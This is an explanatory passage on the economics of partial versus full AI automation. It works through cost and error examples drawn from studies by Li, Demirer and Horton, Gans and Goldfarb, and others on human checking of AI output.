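The model can't identify the safest level of automation because it treats all levels as equally accurate. In the model, people reduce any uncertainty the AI leaves to the usual standard, so errors are no more common under partial automation than under manual work or full automation. The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which many students followed a wrong diagnosis, gives reason to doubt that assumption.

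A small shortfall in accuracy could make full automation cheaper. Suppose the factory sorts a million parts over the five years, and the error rate of people working with the AI is half a percentage point above the standard. At $300 an error, the extra 5,000 errors would cost $1.5 million. With the original $1 million set-up cost, partial automation would then cost $5.5 million, compared with $5 million for full automation. But partial automation could still be cheaper if errors by an unattended machine did more damage.

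In the model, firms also have no reason to buy a system that is more accurate than their workers, because the saving stops growing once the system reaches the required accuracy. Where an error can kill someone, the safest choice may be to pay for a much better machine, even if partial automation with a mediocre one is cheapest. Li and colleagues argue that systems better than people will usually become worth building later than systems that match people, and they leave the cost of errors to future work.

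### The price of keeping a person

In the model, the time a person needs is proportional to the uncertainty that remains, so an AI that removes 90% of the excess uncertainty leaves the person 10% of the work. Li and colleagues base this on experiments from the 1950s in which people took longer to choose when there was more uncertainty, and on later studies of reading and simple decisions. But someone who checks a machine's answer usually still has to look at the case.

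In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than unaided people, so by the formula people should have had nothing left to do. Yet seeing the AI's probability saved them only about 3 seconds per statement. Their pay depended on being right, which gave them a reason to keep searching, but the result suggests that involving a person at all has a fixed cost.

Such a cost can make partial automation more expensive than full automation. In the factory example with the $1 million set-up cost, suppose the factory must pay $2 million of the $6 million wage bill however little work people do, because it has to train someone and keep them on every shift. The cheapest partial system would then cost $5.6 million, compared with $5 million for full automation.

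*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies the related fixed cost of checking AI output. In its model, a job is a sequence of steps. If AI does one step, a person checks the result, and the AI tries again until it succeeds. If AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last one. In the paper's main example, if we take the times as minutes, a person spends 4 minutes checking each AI attempt at the third step.

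| Step | Time by hand | Expected human time with AI | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 26.3 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 11.7 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4.4 | 90% |

If the firm considered each step separately, it would give the first two to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three, an attempt succeeds 26% of the time, so the firm needs about 3.9 attempts, which take 15.6 minutes at 4 minutes of checking each. The second step should go to AI even though a person does it in about half the time, because handing it to a person would require another stop.

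A person still checks the end of the chain, so this is not unattended automation. The saving also depends on that check taking 4 minutes no matter how many steps came before it. If checking the whole chain took a little over 9 minutes, the chain would save nothing compared with assigning the steps separately.

The model also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker instead passed one bad result in ten, over a fifth of the results the firm accepted from the chain would be bad, compared with about 1% for the third step alone. The chain is worse because AI fails at it nearly three times for every success, so many more bad results reach the checker. The cheapest arrangement could therefore be far more hazardous than the one that uses more human time.

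Whether a chain of AI steps saves time also depends on the order of the work. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI should do both, which cuts the total to about 24 minutes.

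As AI improves, the best arrangement can change abruptly. In an example with one hard step and one easy step, a firm uses no AI until the AI's quality passes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The firm then gives AI the easy step, and at about 0.92 it gives AI both. Partial automation is cheapest in this example over the wide range between those two values.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at records of which work steps people give to AI. These steps were next to one another far more often than by chance, and similar steps were more likely to go to AI when their neighbours did. This is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show that firms save money by automating in blocks.

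### When one weak step spoils the rest

Partial automation can also be the worse choice when the quality of the product depends on every task being done well. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one task done badly lowers the value of the rest. They find that automation may be profitable only if a firm automates several tasks together, even when the machines improve smoothly.

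In an invented example, a product is worth $100 if two steps both go right and nothing otherwise. A worker gets each step right 70% of the time. A machine gets a step right 95% of the time and costs $19 per item. Ignoring wages, the expected value per item after machine costs is $49.00 by hand, $47.50 with one machine and $52.25 with two. One machine isn't worth buying, but two are, because each makes the other's work less likely to be wasted.

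Gans and Goldfarb also describe an effect that favours partial automation. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others. If that extra time raised the worker's success rate on the remaining step from 70% to 85%, the value with one machine would be $61.75 per item, $9.50 more than with two machines. Partial automation would then be best unless dismissing the worker saved more than this difference. Whether complementary tasks lead a firm to automate everything or nothing therefore depends on how much better people do the remaining work when they can concentrate on it.

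Learning can also make the best level of automation jump. According to the working paper *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task can make a worker more productive at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster adds little or nothing to output, because workers still do some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks machines can't do, but automating the rest adds more.

In Li and colleagues' model, every reduction in loss saves the same amount of work, so the firm eventually stops automating because accuracy becomes too expensive. If later reductions save more work than earlier ones, the case for stopping partway is weaker, because the savings may keep up with the rising cost.
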